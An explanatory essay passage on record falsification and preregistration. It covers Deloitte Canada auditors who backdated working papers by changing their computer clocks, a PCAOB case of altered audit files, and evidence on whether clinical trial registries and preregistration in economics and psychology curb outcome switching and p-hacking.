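Deloitte's Canadian firm changed its audit software to try to prevent false sign-off dates. Auditors sign off a working paper when they finish or review it. Until an update on 7 November 2016, the software let them choose the sign-off date, although the firm instructed them to use the actual date and add a note if they had completed the work earlier. After the update, the software stamped each sign-off with the date on the user's computer clock.

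Some auditors responded by changing the clock. CPA Ontario, the province's accounting regulator, brought a disciplinary case against the firm. According to the *Settlement Agreement* that ended the case, at least 35 people backdated about 930 working papers in at least 39 audits. They ranged from students to partners, including some of the partners responsible for reviewing the quality of audits. More than half the time, the firm had already issued its report on the client's accounts, and the auditor set the clock back to a date before the report. The true date would have shown that someone had signed off the paper too late, and would have raised the question of whether the work was also done late.

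Before the update, some staff in the firm's national office realised that users might change their clocks. They looked for a way to prevent or detect this and concluded that there was none. The office then considered telling auditors explicitly not to do it, but decided that a warning might spread the idea. After the update, the firm's documentation guide no longer included the instruction to use the actual sign-off date.

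In early 2017 two partners learned what was happening and told their own teams that it was unacceptable, but they did not tell the firm's leadership. Leadership found out in February 2018, when a partner reported the practice at an office in another province. The next month the firm blocked staff from changing their clocks, about sixteen months after the national office concluded that no solution was available. At least one partner kept backdating until May.

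The auditors told the firm's investigators that they wanted the date to show more accurately when they had done the work. Some also said that adding a note to explain a late sign-off was inconvenient, and that they lacked clear direction. The firm concluded that they had "tried to do the right thing but in the wrong way". This view has some merit, because the old program let people use one date field for both the day they did the work and the day they signed for it. But CPA Ontario's investigators found that in many cases the chosen date was not the day the auditor had completed the work. Some auditors had picked a date that matched a colleague's sign-off, or one on or before the date of the audit report.

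If the auditors' account is even partly true, some of them falsified a record to avoid writing a short note. In the deterrence model, the gain was tiny, but the chance of a penalty also appeared tiny, and changing a clock takes only a few seconds. People with far less to hide than a backdating executive may still get around a control that adds work to a busy day.

The update may nevertheless have reduced backdating. The firm audited roughly 800 clients, and investigators found altered clocks in only 39 audits, but nobody knows how often auditors chose false dates under the old program, so the two periods can't be compared. The 930 papers are also a minimum, because the computers' logs of clock changes went back six months at most. Investigators found most of the cases by reading about 83,000 emails, which would not reveal anyone who backdated without writing about it. The firm's inquiry identified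 25 people in Ontario, and CPA Ontario later raised the number to 35.

The same gaps make it hard to know whether the audits suffered. The firm maintained that they had not, but its reviewers had not rated the importance of 731 of the 930 papers, and on seven of the audits it never told the lead partner about the backdating. CPA Ontario criticised the firm for accepting its auditors' explanations with too little scepticism.

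The technical mistake was to take the time from a machine that the auditor controlled. A time-stamping authority of the kind that Haber and Stornetta described uses its own clock, so changing the time on a laptop would not have affected the time stamp. For a reader of the file, the weak version may even have been worse than none, because its date looked like independent evidence, whereas anyone who knew the old program knew that an auditor had typed in the date.

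In September 2021 the firm agreed to pay a US$350,000 fine to the PCAOB and C$100,000 to Canada's national audit regulator for the costs of its investigation. In October 2023, almost seven years after the first auditor changed a clock, CPA Ontario (2023) announced a further fine of C$900,000 and costs of C$695,000. The firm had already disciplined twelve partners and twelve employees, with sanctions that ranged from a written reprimand to serious losses of pay and career prospects.

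### Altered files and the fall in enforcement

At Deloitte Canada, people usually entered the false dates while completing the file. By contrast, Heber Maughan, an audit partner, created and changed working papers for five audits several months after the deadline for closing the files, then gave them to PCAOB inspectors in 2020 and 2023. Some of the false sign-off dates suggested that Maughan had prepared the papers during the original audits. When the PCAOB began an investigation, Maughan gave its staff the same altered papers, as well as papers from three more audits with changes made over two years after the deadline. In February 2025 the PCAOB (2025) permanently barred Maughan from working for any firm registered with it.

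Maughan settled without admitting or denying these findings. The PCAOB reduced the fine from $75,000 to $10,000 because of Maughan's finances. The rule against altering a closed file already applied to all eight audits, but it evidently did not prevent alteration. Here the prospect of an inspection led to falsification, because it gave an auditor with inadequate files a strong reason to improve them. If the PCAOB had held a hash of each file from the day it closed, it could have detected the changes as soon as Maughan handed over the papers. A hash would not have exposed papers falsified before the file closed, as they were at Deloitte Canada.

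In the deterrence model, enforcement determines how often a careful reading leads to a penalty. The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, down 27 percent from 51 in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Penalties in cases about audit performance fell by half, from $35.5 million to $17.6 million. The PCAOB completed 28 such cases in 2025 before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five in the rest of the year.

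The 37 actions in 2025 were about the average for the previous five years, so the year was low only in comparison with a busy 2024. The fall in penalties depends heavily on a single $25 million fine in 2024, without which that year's total would have been about $10.5 million, less than in 2025. The near halt after July, which the annual totals hide, is more worrying. So is the fall in the number of individuals facing action in audit cases, from 25 to 12, the lowest in six years. An auditor deciding whether to change a date may care more about a personal penalty than about a fine the firm will pay. However, Cornerstone Research's figures cover all types of violation and do not show whether auditors altered more files as enforcement declined.

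Enforcement may have picked up again since then. In November 2026 the PCAOB revoked the registration of 97 audit firms, the largest mass revocation in its history (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). In the same month it set up five specialist units in its enforcement division (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). One of them is for international cases, which made up about half of the audit cases and more than 90 percent of the penalties in 2025.

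## Clinical trial registries

A clinical trial registry is a public database run by an outside body, whereas an audit file stays with the firm that wrote it. Researchers describe their trial in the registry, ideally before the trial starts, and the registry keeps every later version with its date. Registration has been common since about 2005, so researchers can compare registered and unregistered trials.

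### What an entry fixes

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by comparing a group that receives it with a group that receives a placebo or an existing treatment. In a trial of a heart drug, researchers might compare the groups' rates of death, heart attack and stroke, as well as their blood pressure and cholesterol. The primary outcome is the measure they name as the main test of the treatment, and the others are secondary outcomes.

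Researchers usually call a difference between the groups statistically significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5 percent of the time when the treatment did nothing (p < 0.05). If they test a useless drug on ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Presenting that outcome afterwards as the main one is called outcome switching. P-hacking is the related practice of trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches significance. The AI team that ran its evaluation five times and filed the best score took advantage of chance in the same way.

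The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and belongs to the US National Library of Medicine. According to *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023), an entry covers the trial's design, primary outcomes, timetable, sponsor and rules on who can take part. It rarely includes a full plan for the statistical analysis, so it does more to prevent outcome switching than p-hacking. Researchers can edit the entry at any time. Anyone can open the old versions with a few clicks, but the main page shows only the latest one.

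Trial registration became widespread after the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents leading medical journals, made it a condition of publication. Trials starting on or after 1 July 2005 had to register before enrolling patients, and trials already under way had to register by September 2005 (Oostrom 2024, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*).

A 2007 US law also required researchers to register many trials of drugs and medical devices, and to post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. Its registration deadline is looser than the journal rule's, because researchers can register up to 21 days after the first participant enrols. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science that tracks compliance, the law had practical effect only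 for trials whose results were due after January 2018.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found that large trials showed a benefit much less often from about 2000, when the registry opened. It covered 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

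The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, from 60 to 64 percent, so tougher comparisons probably don't explain why benefits became rarer. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, about 48 percent of the later trials could have reported a success, not far below the 57 percent of earlier trials that did.

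Registration could therefore account for most of the drop, but funding for 18 of the 25 later trials started before 2000, when there was no ClinicalTrials.gov to record the original choice of outcome. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it had an entry before publication, even if the entry came after the trial began. An entry filed halfway through could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show what caused the decline. They mention that ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and that the NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials.

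The later trials also used more demanding outcomes. About half of the earlier trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list judged a treatment by measures such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. But this explains little of the decline. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, the share that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

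### The jump at the 5 percent threshold

Decker and Ottaviani compared drug trials registered on time with those registered late, using results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov for 4,810 trials. Of these, 3,604 were registered by the day they started and 1,206 afterwards.

If nobody manipulates the results, a p-value of 0.049 should be about as common as one of 0.051. Decker and Ottaviani converted each p-value into a z-score, which rises as the p-value falls and equals 1.96 when the p-value is 0.05, and looked for a jump in the number of results at that point. In trials registered late, primary results were 54 percent more common just above 1.96, where they count as significant, than just below it. Trials registered on time showed no detectable jump. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group, which makes sense because researchers gain less by manipulating them.

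The jump came mainly from trials registered after more than a tenth of their duration had passed. Researchers who wait that long have more opportunity to see how the trial is going before they commit to an outcome. The jump could also arise without p-hacking if researchers left out results that just missed significance, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A second method, the caliper test, counts the results in a narrow band on each side of the threshold. Decker and Ottaviani used z-scores from 1.76 to 2.16, or p-values from about 0.078 down to 0.031. In this band, 63.3 percent of the late group's results were significant, 8.6 percentage points more than in the group that registered on time. The caliper test is cruder than the first method, but researchers can use it in a regression that controls for other differences between trials.

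Careful teams may be more likely to register on time, which would make their results look cleaner even if registration itself had no effect. The trials registered on time did show other signs of care: 57.5 percent had an independent committee to monitor the data, compared with 46.4 percent of the late ones. Controlling for such features barely changed the gap in the caliper test. When Decker and Ottaviani compared only trials by the same sponsor, the gap was 10 to 12 points, though with more uncertainty.

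The comparison within sponsors is the best answer to the problem of selection, but it is fragile. Decker and Ottaviani chose the width of the band partly by looking at the distribution of results. Halving that width eliminates the gap within sponsors, and increasing it by half shrinks the gap to between two and four points, which could easily be chance. A large university or drug company also employs both careful and careless teams, and the registry holds too little information about individual researchers to compare trials run by the same person. The jump at the threshold is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the choice of band.

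Neither test is well suited to finding outcome switching. Suppose a team measures ten outcomes and always reports the one with the lowest p-value. Its reported p-values will tend to be low, but they won't cluster just below 0.05. The smooth curve for trials registered on time is therefore good evidence that few teams adjusted borderline results to make them significant, but much weaker evidence that they kept to their original outcomes. The sample is also unusual, because fewer than one in ten eligible trials had posted a usable p-value, and those that had were larger and better designed than the rest.

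### Drug makers and their own drugs

Oostrom studied a different kind of bias, in which a drug tends to look better when its manufacturer pays for the trial. Companies may simply fund trials of better drugs, so Oostrom compared trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different sponsors. For instance, Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

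Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of this difference seems to arise because companies left some trials unpublished. Trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug performed better, while the relationship was weak for other drugs. Oostrom estimates that adding the missing trials would remove about 50 to 90 percent of the sponsorship effect, depending on how many are missing. These estimates rest on strong assumptions, including that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones that became available.

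Oostrom found that the advantage of sponsored drugs was 70 percent smaller after the journal rule. It fell from 0.22 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the results vary) in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 in later ones. Among trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov in advance, the advantage was approximately zero, although the difference from other trials was only weakly significant.

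The registered trials were on average about ten years more recent, and much else changed in that decade. The US passed a law on posting results in 2007, and publishing a disappointing result became more normal. Oostrom accepts that the effects of registration are hard to separate from these changes. Still, a registry is a plausible remedy for this bias, because a company can't easily hide the existence of a trial it has already listed in public.

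Registering trials makes it possible to count those with missing results, but it does not ensure that the results appear. Oostrom found 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Only 23 percent of them had results in the collection of studies, which ran to 2015.

### Registered and unregistered trials across medicine

A broader study by Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (2017), published in the medical journal *BMJ*, found a much smaller difference. It examined 1,122 randomised trials from December 2012, in any field of medicine. The primary result favoured the new treatment in 52.1 percent of the registered trials and 60.9 percent of the unregistered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and other features, registered trials were 13 percent less likely to report a favourable primary result (95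 percent confidence interval, 2 to 22 percent). Odutayo and colleagues concluded there was little evidence of a difference.

That is a cautious reading of a modest but statistically significant result. The timing of registration made little difference, which is a bigger problem for the claim that registration improves reporting. Trials registered late were 12 percent less likely than unregistered trials to report a positive result, compared with 13 percent for trials registered in advance. If the benefit came from committing to an outcome beforehand, registering late should have helped less. The similar figures fit the idea that better teams both register at some point and report more honestly. Registered trials were in fact larger, and their reports were more likely to explain how patients had been assigned to groups.

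However, the share of positive results is a blunt measure of manipulation, because a positive result may be correct and a dishonest trial can still fail to produce one. Decker and Ottaviani looked only at the suspicious results around the threshold, so they could detect manipulation that hardly changes the overall share of positive results. The two studies also drew on different trials, since Odutayo and colleagues included surgery, behavioural treatments and many small journals, so their results don't contradict each other. But Decker and Ottaviani cite work by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys that found no sign that the journals' rule had reduced publication bias.

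Registration may also matter more in universities than in companies. In the *BMJ* study, among trials without industry money, registered ones were 25 percent less likely than unregistered ones to report a positive result, while industry trials showed no difference. The contrast was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared in some checks. *The Unfolding SPIRIT of Science* (Guzman, Jelveh and Kogut) found a similar split with a different method. It analysed 10,072 p-values for primary outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov, 22 percent of them from academic trials. The academic p-values had irregularities near 0.05 that suggest p-hacking, but the industry p-values showed little sign of them.

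This and Oostrom's finding that company funding makes a drug look better could both be true, because a company can publish honest p-values and still mislead doctors by not publishing its failed trials. An academic who needs a publication from a single trial has more reason to manipulate the p-value. A registry could in principle help with both problems, since its list of trials can reveal unpublished ones and its dated record of outcomes can reveal later changes.

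All the academic trials that Guzman and colleagues studied were in the registry, so registration alone evidently did not stop p-hacking. They found less p-hacking in trials that began after the release of SPIRIT 2013, a 33-item checklist for writing a trial's plan. SPIRIT asks researchers to define their outcomes and statistical methods in detail before they start. Trials whose entries used language closer to the checklist also showed less p-hacking. This result has the same selection problem, because careful researchers are likely to write careful entries. But it fits the idea that a precise commitment is harder to get around than a short one.

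### What the version histories contain

Because the registry keeps old versions of each entry, readers can check whether researchers kept to their outcomes. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined the full registry history of 1,746 randomised trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017. In 393 trials (23 percent), the researchers changed a primary outcome in the registry after the trial had started. In 142, the change was major, meaning they added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. An early summary from the same project, *A Comprehensive Assessment of Changes to Prespecified Trial Outcomes*, reported a higher figure, 592 of 1,747 trials, but it counted outcome changes of any kind.

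Changes came at every stage, and some trials changed their outcomes two or three times.

| Period in which the entry changed | Trials with any change to a primary outcome | Trials with a major change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the start to completion | 167 | 66 |
| From completion to publication | 159 | 49 |
| After publication | 131 | 36 |

The changes after completion are the most suspicious, since the researchers may already have seen the data. Holst and colleagues could not tell whether a team had seen its data before making a change, because registries don't record when a team closes its dataset or begins the analysis. The changes after publication can make the current entry match the published paper.

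Holst and colleagues then compared the registry entries for a random sample of 292 trials with the published papers. In 120 trials, the primary outcome in the paper differed from the latest registry entry. In another 41, the paper matched the latest entry, but older versions showed that the outcome had changed since the trial began, so a reader who checked only the latest entry would have missed the change. Altogether, the primary outcome changed in 161 trials, or 55 percent, and the trial researchers disclosed the change in only two of the papers.

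Most of these changes may be harmless. Holst and colleagues counted added detail about an outcome, such as who would record a patient's seizures, as a minor change, and only 67 of the 292 trials had a major one. The reviewers also often disagreed at first about whether a paper matched its entry. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* reports substantive changes in 51 of 54 trials, but the most common kind was a clearer or more specific definition. Still, 26 of the trials had a high-impact change to a primary outcome.

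Researchers should disclose a change to a registered outcome even when they have a good reason for it. Disclosure was more common in trials of Covid-19 treatments, but still rare. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that 104 of 212 trials published a different primary outcome from the registered one, and that researchers justified the switch in 16 of those 104.

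A registry entry with no changes can also be misleading. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* covers trials published in leading journals after the 2005 rule. Researchers made major changes to 20 of the 31 entries filed before they recruited patients, but to only 11 of the 118 filed later. Someone who registers late has fewer decisions left to revise and may already know which outcome looks promising. Ranking these trials by fewest changes would therefore have favored those registered late.

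Late registration was common long after the journals had banned it. The registered trials in the *BMJ* study were all published more than seven years after the rule took effect, yet about 63 percent of them had been registered more than a month after they started. Only about a quarter of all the trials in that study appeared in journals that endorsed the committee's rules, so many researchers could publish elsewhere. The drug trials that Decker and Ottaviani followed did better, with the share registered on time rising to about 80 percent.

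### COMPare's letters to the journals

In late 2015 a team led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford tried to get journals to correct such papers as soon as they appeared. For six weeks its project, COMPare, checked every trial in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. Of 67 trials, 58 had omitted outcomes or added new ones without saying so, and the team wrote to the journal about each one.

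Goldacre and colleagues reported in 2019 that the journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that an outcome chosen in advance can turn out to be a poor one, and that comparing a paper with a registry cannot replace editorial judgment. Some changes do improve a trial, but COMPare objected to undeclared changes, and all five journals endorsed reporting guidelines under which researchers should declare them.

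The letters matter for the deterrence model because journals are in the best position to punish outcome switching. They can refuse to publish a paper until its authors explain the change. Holst and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that most peer reviewers never open the registry. If that is right, and editors resist corrections when someone else checks it, a researcher has little to fear from even a perfect record of every version.

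### Notices and fines in the United States

US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fine those who fail to register a trial or post its results, and the fines can exceed $10,000 a day. In practice, the agency first sends a warning called a pre-notice. If that doesn't work, it can send a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the recipient 30 days to fix the problem before fines become likely. A company can therefore wait for the formal notice, post its results and probably pay nothing.

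A sponsor that breaks the reporting law may never receive a notice. The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law. By April 2026 it had sent 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices shows no fine for any of the eight. After a campaign group petitioned the FDA, the agency began to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

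The FDA became more active in 2026. On 30 March it sent reminders about missing results to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, by its own count. Results were missing for 29.6 percent of the trials it had analysed, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

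Results often arrive late even for approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) looked at 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that the average time to post results exceeded the one-year limit.

About 70 percent of the trials that the FDA analysed had reported results, although the deterrence model predicts that companies and researchers would mostly ignore a law enforced with so few notices and no fines. Many sponsors may comply because the law requires it, or because they worry about their reputation or future funding. Leaving out the other 30 percent could still do a lot of damage if most of those trials failed, and the FDA says that sponsors often withhold negative results.

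### Choices made before registration

A company that can't change its registered outcome later could design the trial to favour its drug from the start. It could compare the drug with a weak competitor, give the competitor at too low a dose, or recruit patients who are likely to respond. It could also register an outcome such as "improvement in symptoms" and decide later which symptoms to count and when to measure them. In each case the registry entry would be on time and the published paper would match it.

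Oostrom provides the best evidence on trial design, but it is limited. Sponsored trials did not differ much from others in dose, length, size, or patients' age, sex and initial severity. Together these features explained about 4 percent of the sponsorship effect, but the confidence interval runs from −38 to 45 percent, so they could account for nearly half of the effect or partly offset it. Oostrom also had no data on some features that a company might exploit, such as how closely the staff monitored patients.

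That estimate leaves out the choice of competitor, because Oostrom compared only trials of the same drugs. Oostrom also found that companies tend to choose weaker drugs for comparison. This is evidence of manipulation at an early stage, but not of displacement, since companies may have done the same before 2005. To show displacement, a study would have to find that companies chose weaker competitors more often after registration became general.

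There is even less evidence on vague outcomes. Holst and colleagues found that some entries became less specific over time, but they did not measure how many were too vague to begin with. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* covers the first months of the pandemic. All 87 of its registry entries named a primary outcome, but 13 of its 53 preprints (papers posted before peer review) did not. Kaplan and Irvin's heart trials shifted towards deaths and heart attacks, which is the opposite of displacement because these leave less room for interpretation than most outcomes. But researchers planned most of those trials before the registry existed, so registration can't have been the reason.

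## Preregistration in economics and psychology

Preregistration means filing a study's design in a dated registry before anyone knows the results. Economics has better evidence than medicine on how much a vague entry constrains researchers, because its main registry lets them choose how much detail to give. The American Economic Association (AEA) opened that registry in 2013 for randomised trials, such as a test of whether a training course raises earnings. An entry must name the primary outcomes, the treatments and the start date, but not much else. Researchers can also attach a pre-analysis plan, which states in detail how they will analyse the data.

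Detail in a preregistration matters because a large experiment gives researchers many results to choose from. Olken's *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* cites a demonstration that researchers with opposite agendas could pick significant results to tell two opposite but coherent stories. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* describes a simulation in which a few ordinary decisions, such as which of two outcomes to report, whether to add participants and whether to drop a condition, together raised the chance of a false positive from 5 percent to over 60 percent. A registration that names only the outcome leaves the other decisions open.

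### Trials with and without a plan

*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. For 83 of the articles, the researchers had registered the trial before it ended, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan.

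Registration alone made no visible difference. Among results near the 5 percent significance threshold, those from preregistered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant than others, a gap that could easily be chance. Among the preregistered trials, however, results were about 10 points less likely to be significant if the trial had a plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated publication bias, meaning how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one.

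| Trials | Articles | Likelihood of publication, significant relative to non-significant results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Preregistered, all | 83 | 1.65 |
| Preregistered with a plan | 44 | 1.38 |
| Preregistered without a plan | 39 | 2.09 |

A result in one of the study's footnotes weakens this seemingly good evidence for detailed plans. In the test around the threshold, trials with a plan did better than preregistered trials without one, but not significantly better than trials with no preregistration at all. If plans restrain researchers, trials with plans should do better than both groups. Part of the gap between the two preregistered groups may therefore come from unusually poor results among the trials without a plan. Perhaps some researchers register with as little detail as possible because they want the credential without the restriction, a possibility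 that Brodeur and colleagues leave to future research.

They also call the analysis of plans exploratory, since they hadn't specified it in advance, and they found no difference at the 10 percent threshold. The researchers in this sample chose to write a plan, so compulsory plans might not have the same effect.

### Vague and late entries

Abrams, Libgober and List (2020), in *Research Registries*, measured how specific the AEA entries were. Their assistants scored the primary outcomes in 300 preregistrations on a scale from 0 to 5. "Health" would score 0, "number of fruits consumed" 2, and "number of bananas consumed at school per week during Spring quarter" 5. The typical outcome scored 2, and none scored 5. Early entries in ClinicalTrials.gov scored about one point higher. Poole, Linden and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, also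 found little specific detail in the plans they sampled.

Vague preregistrations can make compliance look better. Brodeur and colleagues checked whether each published result used an outcome from the registration and found that about a third did not. The share that did was 74 percent for vague registrations and 68 percent for specific ones, presumably because almost any measure can match a vague outcome such as "female empowerment".

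Some economists think that long plans aren't worth the effort. Drawing on their experience as researchers and editors, Duflo, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Praise of Moderation* that filling in the registry's standard fields usually provides the main benefits, and that more detail makes sense only in particular cases, such as some studies of subgroups. A full plan takes time to write, which is harder to find for junior researchers with few assistants. The data are inconclusive on whether the extra detail is worthwhile. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence at the 5 percent threshold that precisely worded outcomes went with less p-hacking, so any benefit of a plan may come from committing to an analysis in advance rather than from naming the outcome more exactly.

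Researchers also register many trials late. Of 1,792 trials that started after January 2014, they registered 47 percent before the intervention began and another 30 percent before it ended. Only 11 percent had a pre-analysis plan. Some researchers seem to register late deliberately. Among 319 researchers with several trials in the registry, Abrams and colleagues found 98 who had registered late more than once, at dates over three months apart, so they can't all have been new to the registry. The AEA's journals require registration for field experiments but accept it as late as the day of submission.

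Researchers who can register late have a reason to wait, because they never have to register a trial that disappoints. In a model by Abrams and colleagues, banning late registration can increase the total number of registered trials, because some researchers who would otherwise have waited register at the start.

### Preregistered and ordinary psychology papers

Psychologists usually treat an analysis plan as part of preregistration, so preregistered psychology studies should show a benefit if the plan is what matters. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 that weren't preregistered, on similar topics, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results and smaller effects.

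| | Preregistered | Ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (as a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Median number of participants | 216 | 116 |
| Studies with a power analysis | 55% | 23% |

Only the last two differences are too large to be due to chance. A power analysis calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Preregistration was therefore associated with better planning, but van den Akker and colleagues concluded that it did not appear to prevent p-hacking.

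The comparison is less decisive than the nearly identical 69 and 68 percent suggest. The confidence interval for preregistered studies runs from about 55 to 79 percent. The team also looked up the result of each registered hypothesis in preregistered studies, but counted nearly every result in the results sections of ordinary papers, including minor ones that researchers had less reason to manipulate. This probably made the ordinary papers look better. Larger samples in the preregistered studies could also hide an improvement, since they detect more real effects, although adjusting for sample size didn't change the result.

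*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) takes a more favourable view, citing studies in which preregistered work reported smaller effects and more null results. But some of those studies included registered reports, which give researchers a different incentive.

### Accepting a paper before the results exist

For a registered report, researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes before the journal decides whether to accept the paper. If it does, it will publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan.

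*Registered Reports* points out that researchers in ordinary publishing have little incentive to report negative results. Ordinary preregistration doesn't change that incentive and only makes manipulation easier to detect. A registered report removes most of the gain from p-hacking, because the journal agrees to publish the study before the results are known. In the deterrence model this lowers G, as the two-day rule did for stock options. A registered report also ensures that someone reads the plan while they can still send a vague one back.

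*An Excess of Positive Results* looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 standard psychology papers. The data supported it in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the standard papers. Researchers may prefer registered reports for claims they already doubt, for instance in replications, and that would lower the share of positive results even if nobody p-hacked. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reforms, notes that this kind of comparison can't identify the cause. Still, the gap of 52 percentage points is large enough to have several causes, and the loss of the incentive to get positive results is probably one of them.

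### Decisions made before the plan

A dishonest researcher could collect the data first, find an analysis that works and then file it as a plan. This is risky with a registered report because reviewers may ask for a design change that makes the existing data useless. Researchers who only post a plan to a registry don't face such requests. Even honest researchers can have trouble proving the order of events. Brodeur and colleagues posted a plan for their own study after they had collected the test results but, they say, before they analysed them. Because they can't prove this order, they ask readers to treat the whole study as exploratory.

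Pilot studies are harder to judge. Researchers who try out an experiment, register it and then repeat it on new participants still have only a 5 percent chance of a false positive in the registered study. That chance rises if they decide afterwards which experiment was the pilot, because they can label a failed experiment a pilot and report a successful one as the study. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 519 experimental economists, in which 60 percent said a preregistration should disclose whether the researchers had already collected pilot data.

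Pilots are especially easy to run in studies that use a language model, since a researcher can run the entire study in private and register it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) concludes that ordinary preregistration can't protect such studies. It proposes that researchers register a study to run on the next model to be released, which they can't have tried yet.

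Maziarz, a philosopher of science, argues that even if every preregistered plan were complete and everyone followed it, researchers could still register methods chosen to produce the result they want. They have a motive to do so because journals favour novel results, including results that contradict earlier ones. Results can depend on choices that experts consider equally acceptable. One study analysed the data from a single brain-imaging experiment in nearly 7,000 ways and got substantially different results. Researchers who know their field can often guess which choices will help them. In a drug trial, comparing the drug with an ordinary sugar pill may make it look more effective than comparing it with a placebo that imitates its side effects. A researcher who suspects that an effect is largest among extreme cases can register a statistical method that gives those cases more weight.

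Maziarz uses the term "pre-hacking" for cases where each team makes one prediction and reports it honestly, but the teams together try many study designs, much as a single p-hacker tries many analyses. The literature then accumulates careful studies that contradict one another.

The argument makes sense, but Maziarz doesn't estimate how often researchers choose designs for this reason. A 2011 study of genetic markers for Alzheimer's disease offers some evidence that researchers favour contradictory results, since it found that early replications tended to be biased against the original result. But the study is too early, and its field too distant, to show that preregistration pushed psychologists or economists towards pre-hacking. The practice also seems less harmful than p-hacking because readers can see from the paper that a trial used a sugar pill, but they can't see the nine analyses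 that a p-hacker threw away.

### How often anyone compares the plan with the paper

Defenders of preregistration reply that a plan doesn't need to bind anyone, because even an incomplete one lets readers see what changed. Researchers often have good reasons to depart from a plan, for example when many participants drop out. In the survey by Imai and colleagues, 83 percent of respondents would allow deviations that the paper clearly explains. Imai and colleagues also cite a study of 27 preregistered papers in the journal *Psychological Science* that found at least one deviation in 89 percent of them.

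Readers can see a deviation only if they open the plan and it is specific enough to contradict the paper. *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* examined 201 articles in the PLOS journals, which publish their peer reviews. An editor or reviewer reported opening the preregistration for 14 percent of the articles, and commented on how it compared with the paper for 10 percent. Others may have checked without saying so. Economists report checking much more often. Of those in the survey who had reviewed a preregistered paper, 40 percent said they always checked the plan and 30 percent said they never did. These answers are self-reported, and the sample probably leans towards supporters of preregistration. When respondents guessed how often reviewers in general check, the median answer was 31 percent.

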